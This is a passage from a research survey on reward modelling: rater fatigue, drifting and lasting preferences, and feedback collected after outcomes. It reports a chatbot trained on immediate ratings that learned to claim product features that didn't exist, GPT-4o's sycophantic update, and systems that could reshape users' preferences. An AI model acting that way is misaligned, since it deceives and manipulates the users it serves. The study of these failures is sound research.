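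To make a preference hold regardless of the operator's instructions, a developer can put it in a separate score that doesn't take those instructions as an input. The score would still need facts about the situation, such as whether the user asked for fiction. The developer can also train the reward model on pairs where the system prompt changes and the label stays the same. If the label flipped with the system prompt in all the training pairs, the model would learn that every preference depends on the instructions.

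Tests should likewise include both kinds of case. *PairPref* (2026) does this for assistants that remember a user's preferences. It keeps the preference and request fixed and changes only the situation, so that the assistant should apply the preference in one case and set it aside in the other. A similar test for reward models could pair an instruction to be brief, which should change the ranking, with an instruction to deny being an AI, which should not.

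Coyne's distinctions help decide who should label each part. The operator can decide the tone of its own product, so annotators can apply the operator's guidelines. Annotators need relevant knowledge to judge whether a medical claim is true. The line between persuasion and manipulation depends partly on values, and an operator who profits from persuasion shouldn't draw it alone. A representative panel would have a better claim to draw it, provided the company agrees in advance to respect the result.

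## Time: fatigue, changing preferences and delayed outcomes

Time can affect which response people prefer. Annotators get tired during a shift, tastes and facts change over the years, and people may judge advice differently once they have acted on it. Datasets that record time usually have a single timestamp for each choice, but fatigue, the date and the delay before an outcome need different treatment.

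### Tired and distressed annotators

An annotator who has compared answers for six hours may stop checking facts or start to prefer whatever is quickest to read. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) defines a "rater state shift" as a systematic, lasting change in an annotator's mood or attention caused by working conditions. A "rater state confound" occurs when the recorded preference reflects this state instead of a stable judgment of quality. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences may shift in the same direction, which the paper calls "correlated rater state bias".

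This use of "confound" is broader than the usual one. Strictly, fatigue is a confounder only if raters also tend to see different comparisons when they are tired, for example because a company leaves the hardest prompts until the end of the shift.

Suppose a fraction $f$ of the labels come from annotators in a shifted state, which raises a response's chance of winning by $\delta$. The pooled share is then

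$$\bar p = p_0 + f\delta$$

where $p_0$ is the share without the shift. In one of the paper's illustrations, $f$ is 0.2 and $\delta$ is 0.15, so an even split becomes 53 to 47 and the learned reward gap is 0.12. With a weak penalty for drift ($\tau = 0.1$), training would multiply the odds of the favoured response by 3.3.

Collecting more labels doesn't remove this shift, even if every annotator works independently. Shared conditions also make the labels less informative. If 1,000 annotators work in groups of 200 and the correlation between labels within each group is 0.1, their labels are as informative as those of 48 independent annotators.

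All these numbers are illustrative, because the paper presents a hypothesis and an audit method but no data. It predicts that distressed annotators favour replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay advice. The proposed pilot would look for this style in three versions of one public language model, but it could not show that annotators' distress caused it. To establish the cause, researchers would need companies' records of who labelled what and when, or an experiment that varied working conditions. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that it applies to preference labelling.

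Even if fatigue favours no particular kind of response, it shrinks the learned reward gaps, as in Xing's formula.

Developers should score responses as rested annotators would judge them. Suppose rested annotators prefer a careful answer to a quick summary by 1 point, tired annotators prefer the summary by 0.5, and tired annotators supply 30% of the labels. A reward model trained without hours worked scores the careful answer 0.51 points higher. If the model receives hours worked in training, the developer can set that variable to the first hour when scoring responses, which gives the rested annotators' preference of 1 point. Averaging over the recorded hours would give 0.55, because the average includes the tired annotators' preferences. A user who says they are tired may well want the summary, but the model should get that information from the conversation history, not from the annotators'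 hours.

This correction works only if raters see each kind of prompt at different levels of fatigue, so developers should randomise the order of the prompts. If all the distressing prompts come last, the model can't separate the effect of fatigue from the effect of the topic.

A slow change in strictness is easier to remove. In *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), people score an agent's behaviour continuously while they watch it, and their standards drift. The method compares only scores from the same five-second window, because standards hardly change in that time, and ignores differences smaller than 5% of the scale. Chatbot annotators who judge two responses side by side avoid the problem automatically, because they apply the same standard to both. Neither approach helps if fatigue changes what people like.

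### Changed minds and inconsistent answers

It is often hard to tell whether someone has changed their mind or is answering inconsistently. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and the same six came up twice in every session. On average, participants departed from their usual answer to a repeated comparison 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They did so more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

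These figures combine repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so they don't separate noise from lasting change. The researchers also fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session, and found that models from two sessions agreed less the further apart the sessions were. Constant random error would lower agreement equally regardless of the time between sessions, so something must have changed over time.

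The change wasn't always an improvement in people's reasoning. Some participants came to rely on fewer facts about the patients, which might reflect a considered view of what matters or a wish to finish sooner. Keswani and colleagues argue that a system should follow changes that come from reflection and ignore those that come from fatigue, but choices alone don't show what caused a change. Asking people why their answers changed would help, although they may not know.

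### Giving old labels less weight

Over longer periods, tastes can change for reasons that a developer does want to follow. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, use a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the reward depends on the time $t$:

$$\Pr(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \text{ at time } t) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w,t) - r(x,y_l,t)\big)$$

The developer wants the reward at the present time $T$, but all the labels are older. The method therefore fits the present reward to the old labels and gives each one a weight that falls with its age:

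$$-\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\log\sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i},T) - r(x_i,y_{l,i},T)\big)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. When it is close to 1, old and new labels count almost equally, as in standard training. Son and colleagues apply these weights to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. They call the result non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO).

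Suppose a dataset has the same number of comparisons in each of 100 weeks. Formal answers beat informal ones 70% of the time in the first 80 weeks and 30% of the time in the last 20.

| $\gamma$ | Weight of a label 10 weeks older than the newest | Estimated share for formal answers | Equivalent weeks of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 100 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 44% | 39 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 35% | 19 |
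| 0.8 | 0.11 | 30% | 9 |

The last column shows how many equally weighted weeks would give an equally precise estimate. With $\gamma = 0.8$ the estimate is right on average, but its random error is more than three times as large as with $\gamma = 1$. If tastes hadn't changed, using $\gamma = 0.8$ would have added this error with no benefit.

The theory shows the same trade-off. In a simplified setting, the best $1-\gamma$ grows with the square root of the total drift, so it doubles when the drift quadruples. The guaranteed error falls with the fourth root of the number of labels, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. Under comparable guarantees for fixed preferences, the error falls with the square root, and halving it takes only 4 times as many. These guarantees are upper limits on the error, and real errors may fall faster.

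The researchers tested NS-DPO with Llama 2 7B on simulated preference drift. In one dataset, answers to opinion questions moved gradually from typical American views to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the latest preferences more than 60% of the time, compared with about 55% for standard training. In other datasets, the labels switched from one reward model's preferences to another's. NS-DPO's advantage reached 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the labels. Without drift, the two methods did equally well.

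In the tests where labels switched from helpfulness to safety, the researchers set $\gamma$ using the date of the switch. A developer wouldn't normally know this date, and no test used preferences that had really changed over time. The exact value of $\gamma$ may not matter much, since in a small synthetic problem accuracy stayed above 80% for any value from 0.5 to 0.97, though low values made training slower. The choice of cut-off mattered more when old labels were dropped entirely. A short window slowed training, and a long one kept outdated labels.

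A developer could also give the model the date as an input. The researchers added the time step to each prompt, and it made no meaningful difference. One possible reason is that the training data covered steps 1 to 100 and the test was about step 101, so the model had to extrapolate to a date it had never seen. Anyone who conditions on the date has this problem, because a deployed chatbot is always used after its training labels were collected.

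### Preferences that don't expire

If a reward model discounts all preferences by age at the same rate, it will give too little weight to lasting ones, such as avoiding nuts because of an allergy mentioned two years ago. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) traced 1,554 sustained interests in records of what people had engaged with online. People kept returning to the interest in 77% of cases, and the interest faded in 13%. Sudden bursts of interest were harder to interpret, since they could come from a passing need or mark the start of a lasting taste. Engagement isn't the same as preferring one response to another, but the figures suggest that discounting everything by age would underweight many preferences that still hold.

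*HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether a model can tell the two cases apart. It simulates six months of conversations with a user, then tests the model on preferences the user hasn't mentioned recently, by default for more than 30 days. Some of these preferences have since changed because of an event in the user's life. For those, the old preference is offered as a wrong answer, so a model that doesn't update fails. A model that ignores old statements fails on the preferences that haven't changed.

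Few personalised reward models are built to handle changing preferences. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes fixed preferences, and note that existing benchmarks mostly record preferences at a single point in time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) uses examples in the reward model's input to adapt it to preferences absent from its training data. The paper proves that response times can provide information about the reward that binary choices lack. It tests the method on synthetic data and records of human decisions, so the method's value for long chatbot responses is still uncertain.

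### What a date can stand for

The votes in the 100-week example would look the same if nobody had changed their mind but the company had replaced its annotators after week 80. Discounting older votes with $\gamma = 0.95$ to keep the reward up to date would then give the new annotators' preferences 65% of the weight, although they supplied only 20% of the labels.

The language models being compared also change. If the informal answers in the last 20 weeks came from a newer and more accurate model, they could win because they were correct. A reward model with the date as an input might treat those wins as a growing preference for informality.

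To find out what the date is a proxy for, a developer can ask the original annotators to judge some of the old pairs again. If their judgments stay the same apart from ordinary noise, the change came from having different annotators or different responses, and the developer should record those variables and account for them directly. This requires keeping in touch with annotators. Kirk and colleagues did so with some of PRISM's participants, but most public datasets provide no way to contact annotators.

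Sometimes the right answer depends on the date, as in the question about South Africa's president. In these cases the reward model does need today's date and a way to find out what is true now. Discounting older labels would help only once enough labels about the new president had arrived.

### Judging advice after the outcome

Annotators usually judge a chatbot's advice before anyone has acted on it, so they have to guess how it will turn out, and the chatbot's words influence that guess. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated shopping assistant to show how this can go wrong. A customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can learn the features of three products only by asking the chatbot. The customer scores 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that fails the requirement, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on how its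 price compares with that of the cheapest suitable one.

Liang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B to simulate customers and supply the preferences. When the simulated customers judged conversations immediately, a chatbot based on Llama 2 7B learned to claim features that the products didn't have. The average satisfaction rating reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average true value of the customers' decisions was −0.71. When the simulated customers bought a product and learned something about the outcome before judging, the average rating fell to 0.41, but the true value rose to +0.18.

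The outcomes can be simulated because the simulation doesn't depend on what the chatbot told the customer. A false claim about 8K resolution raises the customer's hopes but doesn't change the television that arrives. An inaccurate simulation adds errors, but the chatbot can't make the outcome look better by lying. When the small chatbot model simulated the outcomes itself, the true value was still positive, at +0.12.

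The researchers also tested chatbots based on Llama 3 8B with 200 people, who rated the service out of 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

| Feedback used in training | Rating before outcome | Rating after outcome | True value | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

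The chatbots were almost equally popular until people saw the results, so a company that collected only the first rating would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The evidence is strong for the shopping task, where one known requirement decides whether a purchase was good. No current simulation can reliably predict the effects of advice about a career or a marriage, and the researchers accept that more complex cases will need other forms of simulation.

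Developers should show the outcome to the annotator but leave it out of the reward model's input. As with the accuracy ratings discussed earlier, the model could learn to credit the outcome instead of the honest answer. The outcome is also unavailable when the model scores a new response. If the outcome affects only the label, the model has to learn which responses tend to lead to good outcomes.

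Real outcomes take longer to collect. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks people to rate a chatbot conversation immediately, and again when it detects a related event such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks, eight participants rated 182 conversations and reconsidered 71 of them. Trust changed between the two ratings ($p = 0.045$), mostly downwards, and participants said they had checked other sources or gone back over their options.

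The study had eight participants and six rated qualities, so one result at this level is only weak evidence. The follow-ups cover only conversations for which the extension detected a later event, so they probably underrepresent advice that people ignored. The study is more useful for showing that developers can collect delayed judgments while letting users decide each time whether to share their browsing history between the conversation and the follow-up.

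### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

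Tests before the release didn't reveal the problem. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI's standard evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. The trial relied on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. Like the new training signal, these measured how people reacted at the time rather than whether the advice had served them well.

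In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement about the update, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. The case shows that a model trained too heavily on short-term approval can pass a large company's checks and reach its users. It's unclear how much users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment.

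### Preferences that the system can change

Long-term satisfaction also has a weakness, because a system can raise it by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) describes Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. If a system shows them to him anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. The first showing scores -100 by his original preferences, and each later one scores +100 by his new ones. The total reaches +100 by the third showing, so a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction, judged at each moment by his preferences at the time, will make him a believer.

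Shortening the period over which the system maximises satisfaction removes this incentive but creates others. Clickbait satisfies users immediately but damages their trust later, so a system will choose it when optimising only one step ahead but not when optimising over a longer period.

Carroll and colleagues represent the problem by letting the reward depend on the person's state of mind $\theta$ as well as on the situation $s$ and the system's action $a$. The total value of what the system does is

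$$\sum_t R_{\theta}(s_t,a_t)$$

and somebody has to decide which $\theta$ to use. Better data would not settle this, because the two Bobs disagree even when the system knows exactly what each of them wants.

If the system uses the earlier preferences, it gains nothing from making Bob easier to please, but people can have good reasons to change their minds. A therapy chatbot that learned its reward while a patient believed something harmful would go on supporting that belief. This rule can also lead the system to change someone. For example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. Under this rule, the system should follow his original ambition by pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, however unhappy he becomes.

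Later preferences benefit from experience, which is why the shopping study waited for outcomes. But people whose preferences were successfully influenced will also approve of that influence, as Bob does when he is glad that the system converted him. Carroll and colleagues argue that standard RLHF resembles judging by later preferences, because people rate a response after it may already have persuaded them.

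The shopping study avoids the problem because the customer wants 8K resolution before and after the purchase, and only their knowledge of the television changes. As a rough test, developers could ask whether the earlier person would have agreed with the later verdict if they had known the facts. If so, the later verdict reflects new information. If not, the system may have changed what the person wants, and their satisfaction alone is not enough to support the later verdict.

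A third possibility is to use reflective preferences, which are what people would want if they were better informed and free of bias. This would let the system help the patient and leave Bob alone. But nobody can observe these preferences, so a developer has to decide which changes count as reflection, and a company may conclude out of self-interest that its users' reflective preferences favour its product. Carroll and colleagues add that maximising even the right preferences can move people away from those preferences, as it did with Derek.

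They also propose a more cautious rule that lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off as without the system. A statistics tutor could pass if the student is glad of the lessons both before and after them. In Bob's case, only doing nothing passes. The rule prevents the system from benefiting one version of a person at the expense of another, but it could also stop a therapy chatbot from challenging a belief the patient still holds.

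Regular retraining doesn't solve the problem, because Bob, now converted, will ask for more conspiracy theories in the next round of labelling. Discounting older labels could make it worse, because the newest labels, which get the most weight, come from people who have used the system longest. A developer can keep some older labels as a reference and collect new ones from people who haven't used the system. If users' tastes move away from those of similar non-users, the system may be the cause, although people who choose to use a chatbot probably differ from those who don't.

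People sometimes state in advance which of their preferences should count. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. A reward model that sees only the latest message will favour placing the order. If it also sees the earlier instruction, it can take Alice's plan into account, but the developer still has to decide whether she may cancel that instruction.
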